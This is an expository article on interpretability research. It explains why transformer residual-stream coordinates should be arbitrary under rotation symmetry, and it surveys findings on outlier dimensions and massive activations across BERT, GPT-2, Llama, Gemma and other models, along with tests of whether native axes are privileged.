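# Outlier dimensions and basis alignment in the transformer residual stream

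## The residual stream and why its coordinates should be arbitrary

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, represent each token of a text (a word or part of a word) as a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. A transformer's layers pass information to one another through that list. The design treats every position in the list, or coordinate, alike. An engineer could replace the numbers with mixtures of one another, adjust the model's weights to match, and get the same output for every text. But in trained models, a few coordinates hold numbers far larger than the rest. Tim Dettmers, who works on running language models in low precision, reported values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), of the AI company Anthropic, asked in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why such values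 should fall on single coordinates.

### How layers read and write

This list of numbers is a vector, usually called the *residual stream*, and each token has its own. The vector has d entries, where d is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 1280 in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole network by following each token's residual stream vector through it. The vector starts as the token's embedding, looked up in a learned table. Each layer then adds two vectors to it, one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities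 of the next token.

A feed-forward block has a simple form. A reading matrix A multiplies the stream x and produces a new list of numbers, the block's neurons. A nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. A writing matrix B turns the result back into a vector of length d, and the model adds that vector to the stream:

x → x + Bσ(Ax)

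Attention has the same form, but the step between reading and writing is more complicated. Three reading matrices produce queries, keys and values from the stream. The products of queries and keys determine how much each earlier token contributes, and an output matrix writes the resulting mixture of values into the stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses σ for everything between the reading matrices and the output matrix, so one formula covers both kinds of block.

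People often call the residual stream "linear" because blocks add to it. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this addition implies much less than the word suggests. Adding a vector v to the stream at one layer changes the output of every later block nonlinearly, so the final stream does not simply shift by v. The argument that follows needs only the weaker fact that each block begins and ends with a matrix multiplication.

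### The rotation symmetry

A *basis* is a set of axes for describing a vector. The *native basis* of the stream has one axis for each number that the software stores, and those numbers are the vector's *coordinates*. The same vector has different coordinates in a different basis. An *orthogonal matrix* R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, and converts between sets of perpendicular axes. It preserves lengths, because |Rx|² = xᵀRᵀRx = xᵀx = |x|², and it preserves angles for the same reason. In two dimensions, a turn of 45 degrees takes (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The length is still 1, but the vector now has two nonzero coordinates instead of one. Orthogonal matrices also include reflections, but "rotation" here covers both.

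Now take a transformer, leaving aside for a moment the rescaling steps between its blocks, and choose any rotation R. Change the weights as follows:

- replace every embedding vector e by Re
- replace every reading matrix A by ARᵀ
- replace every writing matrix B by RB
- replace the unembedding matrix U by URᵀ

At the start, the new model holds Rx where the old one held x. Suppose this is still true when the stream reaches some block. The block reads (ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax, because RᵀR cancels. The nonlinear function therefore receives exactly the numbers that it received in the old model, and it returns the same result. The new writing matrix turns this result into RBσ(Ax), and the addition gives

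Rx + RBσ(Ax) = R(x + Bσ(Ax)).

So the stream leaves the block as R times the old stream, and the same argument applies to the next block. After the last block, (URᵀ)(Rx) = Ux, so the two models assign the same scores to every token.

The same argument applies to attention, provided that R is the same for all tokens. Reading matrices produce the queries, keys and values, so these don't change, and neither do the attention weights that depend on them. In the theorem that Ashkboos and colleagues prove, a constant offset ("bias") stays the same if a block adds it just after reading, but rotates with the stream if the block adds it when writing. They call the result *computational invariance* and use it to compress models.

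Rotation and the nonlinear function σ do not have to be interchangeable for this to work, because the rotation cancels before σ acts and returns afterwards, as Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) point out in their short version of the proof in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. Rotating the neurons inside a feed-forward block, however, can change the result. If σ sets negative values to zero and two neurons have the values (1, −1), applying σ and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then applying σ gives (1.41, 0). The choice of axes therefore matters for neurons, and Ferrando and colleagues say this is why single neurons are more likely to have their own meaning. No comparable function acts on the stream between blocks.

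### What normalization permits

Without normalization, the proof would work for any invertible matrix S, with S replacing R and S⁻¹ replacing Rᵀ. Elhage and colleagues state the argument in this general form. Real transformers normalize the stream before each block uses it, so the argument applies to fewer matrices in them.

Many recent models use RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

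N(x) = x / √(|x|²/d + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A rotation does not change |x|, so N(Rx) = RN(x), and the proof still holds with N(x) in place of x at every reading step.

A map that changes lengths does not commute with RMSNorm. For example, with two coordinates and ε = 0, suppose S multiplies the first coordinate by 10. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1) unchanged, but applying S, normalizing, and then undoing S gives about (0.14, 0.14). For (0, 1), the same steps give the same result as RMSNorm alone. The error depends on the vector, and no fixed matrix applied later can correct it.

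In general, suppose some matrix M undoes the effect of S, so that MN(Sx) = N(x) for every x. Then MSx must be a multiple of x for every x, so MS must be a multiple of the identity. The equation then forces S to stretch all vectors by the same factor. S is therefore a rotation, apart from an overall change of scale that RMSNorm cancels when ε is zero. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) moves from invertible matrices to orthogonal ones at the same point, in a proof that nobody can recover a transformer's unembedding matrix exactly from its outputs alone.

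In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned *gain* after the division. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the block reads A(GN(x)). G generally does not commute with R, so we first fold the gains into A. Multiplying column i of A by the gain of coordinate i gives AG, which we use as the new reading matrix, with all the gains set to 1. Since (AG)N(x) = A(GN(x)), this leaves the function unchanged, and we can then rotate as before. Each normalization step has its own gains, which we fold into the matrices that read immediately after it.

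Folding the gains works because current models normalize each block's input, not the stream itself. Early transformers normalized the stream after each addition, so their gains act on the stream that continues to later layers, and removing them would require an extra matrix on that path.

If the gains stay where they are, the symmetry shrinks drastically, as Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. The rotated gains must again form a diagonal matrix at every normalization step. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, the only rotations that satisfy this reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models and found no such pair in any of them. The gains therefore distinguish the coordinates, but only in the way the software stores the model, since the folded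 copy computes the same function without them. The symmetry does not determine whether the gains influence what a model learns during training.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. This removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), which makes that direction special. A rotation still commutes with the subtraction if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative, and a large family of rotations that mix the coordinates meets this condition. The all-ones direction also makes the same angle with every native axis, so it gives no reason for one coordinate to differ from another.

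Ashkboos and colleagues remove even this exception by building the mean subtraction into the embeddings and the writing matrices. This loses nothing, because no block ever reads the mean. LayerNorm then has no mean left to subtract and acts as RMSNorm. The number of coordinates can also change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the symmetry to rectangular matrices with perpendicular unit columns, which map a model's stream into a wider vector without changing what the model computes.

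The algebraic result also holds approximately in computer arithmetic. When Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model with a suitable normalization, its loss changed far less than it does between random seeds.

### What an arbitrary basis predicts

Every trained transformer thus has a continuous family of rotated versions that give the same outputs and therefore the same training loss. Training could still favor some of these versions over others, so predicting that it won't requires assuming that the starting weights and the training procedure also treat all axes alike. Elhage and colleagues make this assumption in order to test it, and if its predictions fail, it is the natural thing to doubt.

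If the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, its native axes are randomly oriented relative to everything the model represents. Consider a *feature*, a property of the text that the model represents as a direction in the stream, and let u be the unit vector along it. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1. Because the direction is random relative to the axes, every coordinate has the same expected square, 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 1280 this is 0.028, so a feature of size 20 would change each coordinate of the stream by roughly 0.56.

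A random direction is very unlikely to fall near an axis. With 1280 coordinates, the chance that any one of them is larger in size than half the vector's length is below one in 10⁷⁰. Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri (2026) note in *ConQuR* that the largest coordinate of a d-dimensional unit vector cannot be smaller than 1/√d, which it equals only when all coordinates have the same size. Random directions come fairly close to this minimum, with a largest coordinate that is typically about 3.5 times 1/√d at this width.

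The d coordinates of one token should also form a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with no extreme values. A standard way to draw a random direction is to draw d independent Gaussian values and divide them by the length of the resulting vector, so the coordinates of one random direction look like a Gaussian sample. A token's stream combines many features. If their directions are independent and random, the stream is a sum of such samples, and sums of independent Gaussian values are also Gaussian.

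### Kurtosis as a test

To check this prediction with a single number, Elhage and colleagues chose *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector it is the average fourth power of the coordinates divided by the square of their average second power:

K = (Σxᵢ⁴ / d) / (Σxᵢ² / d)²

Many definitions subtract the mean coordinate first, which makes little difference at these sizes. A Gaussian distribution has kurtosis 3. Some authors subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", but the values here are plain kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues computed kurtosis across the coordinates of each token, rather than across many tokens for one coordinate, and averaged the results.

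The value 3 does not depend on the argument about features. Any nonzero vector has an expected kurtosis of 3d/(d + 2) after a uniformly random rotation, or 2.995 for d = 1280. The standard deviation across individual rotations is about 0.14.

A single coordinate can strongly change the measure. For example, suppose d = 1280, with 1279 coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and one coordinate equal to 20.

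- The fourth powers add up to about 1279 × 3 + 20⁴ = 163,837, which averages 128.0 per coordinate.
- The squares add up to about 1279 + 20² = 1679, which averages 1.312.
- The kurtosis is 128.0 / 1.312², or about 74.

A random rotation preserves the vector's length, so the squares still add up to 1679. But the large value is now spread over all 1280 coordinates, the largest of which is around 4, so the sum of the fourth powers drops sharply and the kurtosis falls from 74 to about 3. This difference is due entirely to the choice of axes, because the vector itself is the same.

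Kurtosis responds very unevenly to the size of the outlier. In the same example, a coordinate of 6 instead of 20 yields a kurtosis of only 3.8, while a coordinate of 100 yields about 1,000. Kurtosis also cannot exceed d, the number of coordinates. In the formula K = d·Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)², multiplying out the squared sum gives all the fourth powers plus other terms that cannot be negative, so the fraction Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)² is at most 1. K equals d when only one coordinate is nonzero. This limit matters when comparing models, because a kurtosis of 700 is close to the maximum for a stream of 768 coordinates but far from it for one of 4,096.

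A kurtosis well above 3 is good evidence that the native basis is a *privileged basis*, meaning that its axes differ measurably from randomly chosen ones, whatever the cause. Randomly chosen axes would almost never give a value such as 74. As a control, Elhage and colleagues rotated the same activations, and the kurtosis fell almost exactly to 3.

A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary. If every coordinate carried exactly one feature and the feature strengths happened to follow a Gaussian, the kurtosis would be 3 even though every axis was meaningful. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most tokens. Special axes can also produce unusually light tails. If every coordinate is either 1 or −1, the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value, and a search for heavy tails would miss this case. Flat and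 heavy-tailed parts of a vector can also offset each other and produce a kurtosis of 3 by coincidence.

### Large, meaningful or necessary

Writing on this subject often conflates three claims: that some coordinates are large, that some coordinates are meaningful, and that the model depends on its particular coordinate system. These claims require different evidence, and any one of them can be true when another is false.

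Kurtosis measures only the size of coordinates. A coordinate that equals 20 at every token of every text would produce the kurtosis of 74 in the worked example, but its value would carry no information about the text. It might still be useful as a constant offset. Conversely, a coordinate could record whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural with values no larger than its neighbours', and no measure of size would pick it out.

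An axis can "carry meaning" in two senses. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, distinguish an axis that recurs in independently trained systems from one that lines up with an interpretable property such as sentiment or number agreement. An axis could have either property without the other. The same procedure can test for both. It matches a model's native axes to a target, either another model's axes or a linguistic property, then rotates them at random and checks whether the match gets worse. Rotation preserves all distances between the vectors, so a worse match must come from the change of axes.

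No transformer of the kind described here needs its native axes to compute its function, at least in exact arithmetic, because a rotated twin computes the same function without them. (Rotating the stream but not the weights will wreck the output, but only because the two no longer match.) A model may still depend heavily on a direction that lies along a coordinate. If setting coordinate 17 to zero ruins its predictions, the model depended on whatever that direction carried. The rotated twin depends on it equally, but there the same damage requires removing a direction that runs through all the stored numbers. An experiment that disables a coordinate therefore measures how important a direction is, but cannot show that the direction had to be a coordinate.

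## Outlier coordinates observed in trained models

Large values in trained transformers follow two patterns. Some coordinates, called *outlier dimensions* or outlier features, are unusually large at most tokens of any text. Others have ordinary values at nearly every token but enormous values, called *massive activations*, at a few tokens, typically including the first token of the text. Studies from 2020 onwards described outlier dimensions, and a 2024 study distinguished massive activations from them, so "outlier" in the older work can mean either.

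### BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

The early reports mostly concern BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one, and its relative RoBERTa. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran movie reviews and Quora questions through the base versions of both models. They recorded every token's vector after every layer, about 3.6 million vectors per model. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the smallest value in 96.60% of the vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the largest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the smallest in 88.19%. If the 768 coordinates were all alike, each would have the smallest value in about 0.13% of vectors.

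In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outliers in the weights instead of the activations. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, whose learned gain and bias for each coordinate directly affect that coordinate's size. The paper counted a coordinate as an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. Such a coordinate would almost never arise by chance. If gains and biases were independent Gaussian values, only about one layer in 180 would contain any coordinate that passed both thresholds, and the same coordinate must pass them in at least six of BERT-base's twelve layers to count as an outlier.

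BERT-base has two outliers by this definition, coordinates 308 and 381. When Kovaleva and colleagues ran Wikipedia passages through the model, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at these coordinates. Judging by the number of weights they changed to disable all the outliers, BERT-small, BERT-medium and RoBERTa have two each, and BERT-large and multilingual BERT have three each. These counts are not strictly comparable because the team loosened the criteria for two models. In BERT-large, a coordinate had to meet the threshold in only a third of the layers, and in RoBERTa the threshold was only two standard deviations.

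The two studies name different outlier coordinates for BERT-base, possibly because they used different copies of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT-base models from two public repositories had outliers in different places and with different signs. Luo and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and found that its largest value usually fell on coordinate 81 instead of 588, which they attributed to different starting weights. The consistent finding is therefore that some coordinate stands out at nearly every token and layer, and nothing about coordinate 588 itself makes it an outlier.

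A third method identifies some of the same coordinates. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) examines the matrices that attention blocks use to read from and write to the stream. Each coordinate has a column of weights in each reading matrix and a row in the output matrix. The paper flags a coordinate when the length of this column or row exceeds the average by four standard deviations, and calls it persistent if it is flagged in at least three layers. In BERT-base, coordinates 308 and 381 are both persistent. Coordinate 308 is flagged only in the output matrix, in 8 of 12 layers, while 381 is flagged mainly in the matrices that produce queries and keys. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is flagged in the output matrix of all 12 layers.

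Outliers appear in BERT and RoBERTa, which normalize the stream itself after each addition. Kovaleva and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2, in the matrix that writes to the stream at the end of each layer. GPT-2 normalizes only what each block reads, so normalizing the stream itself may not be the cause of the outliers.

### Outliers above magnitude 6

Outlier dimensions became a practical problem when engineers tried to run large models with 8-bit numbers. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) examined ten models with up to 13 billion parameters: four GPT-2 models, EleutherAI's GPT-J, and five models from Meta. They looked at the values entering the matrices of attention blocks and the first matrix of each feed-forward block. They counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude was 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at no fewer than 6% of token positions.

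The team chose a magnitude threshold of 6 because 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once all values at least that large stayed in 16-bit precision. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier feature. The next most common candidate in that model appeared in only one layer.

In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same 6 coordinates. No model up to 13 billion parameters had more than 7 such coordinates. Almost all of the outliers kept one sign, always positive or always negative. Dettmers and colleagues also reported that in small models a coordinate might be an outlier in some layers for one text and not for another, while in large models it was an outlier in most layers or in none.

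### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied single values in the stream, each belonging to one token and one coordinate. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output, or more. They describe the definition as loose, but the values they found leave little doubt about most cases:

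| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | the first token, and the first period or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | the first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

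In Llama 2 13B, the second-largest activation magnitude is 781 and the third-largest is 51, so only two activations are massive. The largest magnitude that Sun, Chen and colleagues report is over 15,000, in Llama 2 70B.

The outlier values barely change with the input text. Over 100 texts, the largest value in Llama 2 13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of the average's magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, the figure was about 6%. Ordinary coordinates in these models have standard deviations larger than their averages.

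To compare massive activations with the outlier features found earlier, Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the definition of outlier features from *LLM.int8()* to the two Llama 2 models and required a coordinate to qualify in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these coordinates carried massive activations.

The definition makes an overlap unlikely in long texts. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a coordinate must reach magnitude 6 at about 246 tokens to pass the 6% threshold, but Llama 2 7B has massive activations at only two tokens. In a text of 20 tokens, the same two would make up 10% of positions, so the coordinate would pass. The separation still shows that the massive coordinates were not also moderately large at hundreds of other tokens.

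Some coordinates with massive activations also have outlying weights, which apply to every token. Dewage and colleagues found that coordinate 2533 in Llama 2 7B, which carries massive activations, stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found an outlying normalization gain at coordinate 2100 in Llama 2 13B. Two studies can therefore classify the same coordinate differently if one measures weights and the other measures activations.

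Massive activations also complicate the use of kurtosis. At the first token of Llama 2 7B, the two massive values account for nearly all of the vector's length. Their average sizes are 2,557 and 1,507, which gives a kurtosis of about 2,500 across the vector's 4,096 coordinates. If one other token has the same kurtosis and the rest have a kurtosis of 3, the average is about 500 over a text of ten tokens but only 4.2 over 4,096 tokens. An outlier dimension that is large at every token would raise both averages equally. An average kurtosis is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text and how its first token was treated.

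### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a different team, give the most detailed account of massive activations in recent models. They studied seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and list five properties that recur across models and texts:

- Massive activations appear only in intermediate layers.
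- They occur in a small number of coordinates.
- These coordinates spike together, at the same tokens.
- The ratios between their values stay almost fixed.
- Only a few tokens have them.

The older numbers for Llama 2 7B are consistent with the fixed ratios. The model's four massive values occur in two coordinates at two tokens. If the two largest values are at the same token, the ratio between the coordinates is 1.69 at that token and 1.68 at the other, where both values are less than a third as large.

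The team recorded the three largest magnitudes after each attention or feed-forward block. These magnitudes rise sharply near the start of the network, stay level through most of it and fall abruptly near the end. The affected tokens have ordinary values until one or two early blocks write extreme values into the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, a single feed-forward block does this in the second of 32 layers, the same layer that Sun, Chen and colleagues had identified.

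The plateau occurs because blocks add to the stream, so a value that one block writes stays there until another cancels it. The middle blocks' contributions to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end, one or a few blocks write values of about the same size but opposite sign, and the sum returns to the normal range. In Llama 2 7B, this happens at block 62 of 64. In all seven models, the canceling blocks lie in the last tenth of the network. The measurements show that the model doesn't build up these values gradually.

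In some other models, including Phi-2 and OPT, the values accumulate over many layers, according to earlier results reviewed in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own measurements, the values in Falcon-2-11B climb in several steps across the intermediate layers. The largest values in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models keep rising with depth instead of leveling off. These Gemma models normalize both the input and the output of each block, while the models that normalize only the input do not show this trend. Owen and colleagues suggest that the extra normalization may be responsible.

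### Why the first token spikes

In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, the spike at the first token depends on position, and almost any token can produce it. Because the first token of a text is often a capitalized word or a special marker, they checked whether its identity mattered by placing each item of a model's vocabulary first in turn. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items produced massive activations in that position. The share was 98.4% in the two Qwen2.5 models, 99.8% in Llama 3 8B and 99.9% in the two Qwen3 models. The same items rarely spiked at later positions.

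Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings remain close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them.

*House of Cards* (2024), however, reports that the first token does not always trigger massive activations in Mistral-7B. A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token always triggered them when it came first, and the first punctuation mark, which could otherwise carry them, then did not. This suggests that massive activations in Mistral depend on the kind of token as well as its position.

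The BOS marker matters even more in Google's Gemma models. Owen and colleagues ran every model with and without it. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only when the marker was present. The Gemma 3 models had them either way, but the values were much smaller without the marker. A researcher who leaves out the marker could wrongly conclude that Gemma 2 has no massive activations. Omitting it also makes all the Gemma models worse at predicting text, so running them with the marker is closer to normal use.

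### What each definition detects

The studies measure different things, and each definition excludes something that another includes. The last row of this table lists the average kurtosis that Elhage and colleagues used.

| Study | What counts as an outlier | What the definition would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | a coordinate that holds the largest or smallest value in most vectors | large coordinates that rarely come first or last; spikes at a few tokens |
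| Kovaleva and colleagues | a coordinate whose LayerNorm gain and bias are both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean in half of the layers | values that other weights make large; models whose layers do not end with a LayerNorm |
| Dettmers and colleagues | a coordinate with magnitude 6 or more in 25% of layers and at 6% of positions | spikes at a few tokens of a long text; outliers in a model where all values are small |
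| Sun, Chen and colleagues | a single value above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | coordinates that are 20 or 50 times larger than the rest at every token |
| Dewage and colleagues | a coordinate whose attention weights are 4 standard deviations longer than average in 3 layers | values that come from feed-forward blocks or embeddings alone |
| Elhage and colleagues | a high kurtosis within each token's vector, averaged over tokens | which coordinate is responsible; spikes at a few tokens of a long text |

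Fixed thresholds can also put similar models in different categories. Owen and colleagues trained variants of a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. In one, the largest value was 235 and the median 0.2, which counts as a massive activation. In another, the largest value was 158 and the median 0.7, which does not. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the median. They also classified a third variant as having massive activations, although its largest value of 1,512 was only about 490 times its median of 3.1. The number of models counted as having massive activations therefore depends somewhat on judgment, at least for models near the threshold.

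### Do outliers require a large model?

*LLM.int8()* reports the well-known result that outliers seem to emerge suddenly at about 6.7 billion parameters. Between the models with 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. The outliers' typical size also jumped, and ordinary 8-bit quantization methods began to fail.

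These numbers describe how outliers spread through the network. They do not show that smaller models lack outliers, which already appear in 65% of layers at 6 billion parameters. In the smallest models, the number of outliers found also depends on the definition. Dettmers and colleagues chose their thresholds to find one outlier in the model with 125 million parameters, so a stricter threshold would have found none and a looser one several.

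The only 6-billion-parameter model in the study is GPT-J, which EleutherAI trained with its own software, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model comes from Meta. Differences in training could therefore have produced part of the jump between the two models.

Dettmers and colleagues concluded that model size is one of several factors behind outliers, along with the amount and quality of training data. Across the models they studied, outliers spread smoothly as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell. The number of outlier features also rose steadily as perplexity fell, but it did not rise steadily with parameter count.

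Outlier coordinates also appear in small models. BERT-small, which has four layers, has two outlier dimensions by Kovaleva and colleagues' definition. When Owen and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch, it developed massive activations in its second layer. Training experiments have also produced outlier coordinates in models with 200 million and 12 million parameters.

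Dewage and colleagues' counts for attention weights do not follow size closely either. OPT-125M has 24 persistent coordinates, 3.1% of its 768, while Llama 2 7B has 54, 1.3% of its 4,096. Llama 3 8B has as many layers and coordinates as Llama 2 7B but three times as many persistent coordinates, 164. The comparison between small and large models is rough, since a coordinate has to stand out in three of 12 layers in OPT-125M but in only three of 32 in the Llama models. Coordinates can therefore qualify more easily in the larger models, which makes OPT-125M's high share more striking.

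The size of massive activations is just as irregular. In the Llama 2 family, the largest value is about 2,600 at 7 billion parameters, about 1,300 at 13 billion and over 15,000 at 70 billion.

Training choices can change these values even when model size stays the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, and the largest activation in their baseline was 3,818. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline reduced it to 1,447, while removing weight decay, the routine shrinking of weights during training, raised it to 12,275. Training on twice as much text improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 but halved the largest activation, to 1,848. The link between better prediction and more outliers in *LLM.int8()* therefore does not extend to the size of massive activations.

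In the larger models that Dettmers and colleagues tested, outliers that appeared at most tokens affected more layers than in the smaller models, and they grew large enough to make simple 8-bit methods fail. Outlier coordinates also occur in smaller models.

### Other model families and vision transformers

Owen and colleagues examined 18 public language models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 3, using the 2024 definition of massive activations. They found massive activations in 17 models when the input included the BOS marker and in 14 when it did not. As in the earlier studies, these activations were few and fell on a few fixed coordinates. Some values in the Gemma 3 models exceeded about 65,000, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, so the team had to run these models in 32 bits.

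The one exception in both conditions was OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its predecessor, OLMo-7B, did have massive activations. A capable language model of ordinary size can evidently work without them, although OLMo-2 may still have outlier dimensions with magnitudes too low to meet the definition.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at first tokens, punctuation and words with little meaning of their own, and suggested that a model loses little information by storing constants there. The survey also found massive activations at meaningful words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, so this explanation cannot cover every model.

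Mixtral-8x7B is the only *mixture-of-experts* model in these studies. Each layer of such a model has several feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only some of them. Mixtral-8x7B has activations of up to 7,100, so this design does not prevent massive activations, but one model is not enough to tell whether it makes them more or less common.

Vision transformers apply the same architecture to images, using small image patches as tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined large versions of three vision transformers. CLIP and DINOv2 had fewer than four massive activations per image. These were again at fixed coordinates, but they occurred on different patches in different images and did not appear until the later layers. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are additional learned tokens that belong to no patch, the massive activations moved to one particular register.

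The third model, MAE, had no massive activations, but its coordinate 927 was large at every token of the image, which makes that coordinate an outlier dimension.

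## Comparing a model's own axes with randomly rotated axes

Outliers occupy only a few coordinates, so their size doesn't show whether the ordinary coordinates differ from random directions. De Varda and colleagues tested this by comparing how well a model's own axes and randomly rotated axes match other language models, human brain responses, and linguistic properties such as grammaticality.

### Matching axes before and after rotation

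The team used a matching procedure from earlier work on vision and hearing, which Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) summarized in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. It has four steps:

1. Give the same sentences to the language model and to the target system. Each coordinate of the model then has a response profile, with one number per sentence, and so does each unit of the target.
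2. On 60% of the sentences, find the coordinate whose profile correlates most strongly with each target unit, whether positively or negatively. Several target units may share a coordinate, so the two systems can have different widths.
3. Keep these pairs fixed, compute their correlations on 20% of the sentences that played no part in the matching, and average over all target units.
4. Rotate the model's coordinates and repeat the matching and scoring.

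Scoring on new sentences is necessary because the search covers many coordinates. With 376 training sentences, two unrelated profiles typically correlate at about 0.05 in either direction, but the best of 768 unrelated coordinates reaches about 0.17 by chance. On new sentences, the correlations of these chance matches average zero.

The score depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a model has two independent coordinates of equal variance, and a target unit correlates at 0.6 with the first and not at all with the second. After a 45-degree rotation, each new axis takes half its variance from each old coordinate, and its correlation with the target drops to 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. The two new axes together still contain all the information about the target, but neither carries as much of it as the first old coordinate did.

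For the experiment, the team drew ten random rotations, applied each in ten equal steps, and averaged the results. A rotation in many dimensions turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle, so a 30% rotation, or three steps, turns each plane by 30% of its full angle.

They also searched for the best possible axes. An optimization program started from the native basis and adjusted the rotation to raise the matching score on the training sentences. They used the remaining 20% of the sentences to decide when to stop. The resulting score is an estimate of the highest score any rotation can reach. The true maximum may be higher, because this kind of search can settle on a rotation that is only locally the best.

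### A small advantage for native axes

The team tested 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers, and three are Mamba models, which also have a residual stream but use a state-space model in place of attention.

The comparison between models paired Pythia-160M, a small open model, with the 11 others and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models matched each other best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it lowered the others. Sharing an architecture therefore makes two models more alike without giving their native axes a larger advantage.

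Randomly rotating the axes lowers the alignment score only from 0.27 to 0.25. If each target unit matched exactly one of 768 independent coordinates, the best axis after a random rotation would keep only about 12% of the correlation, and the score would fall to about 0.03. The much smaller drop means that what two models have in common is mostly spread over many coordinates.

The brain data came from functional MRI, which records blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. In two experiments, nine people had read all or part of the same set of 627 sentences. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, losses of about 17% and 27%. These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 and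 0.13 on average.

The linguistic targets included labels for whether an invented word had the correct ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a category statement was true (for example, "caterpillars are insects" or "caterpillars are gems"). The team also used people's ratings of 13,372 words on six sensory qualities and three emotional ones, such as pleasantness.

| Target | Average advantage of native over rotated axes | Models or pairs with an advantage |
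|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
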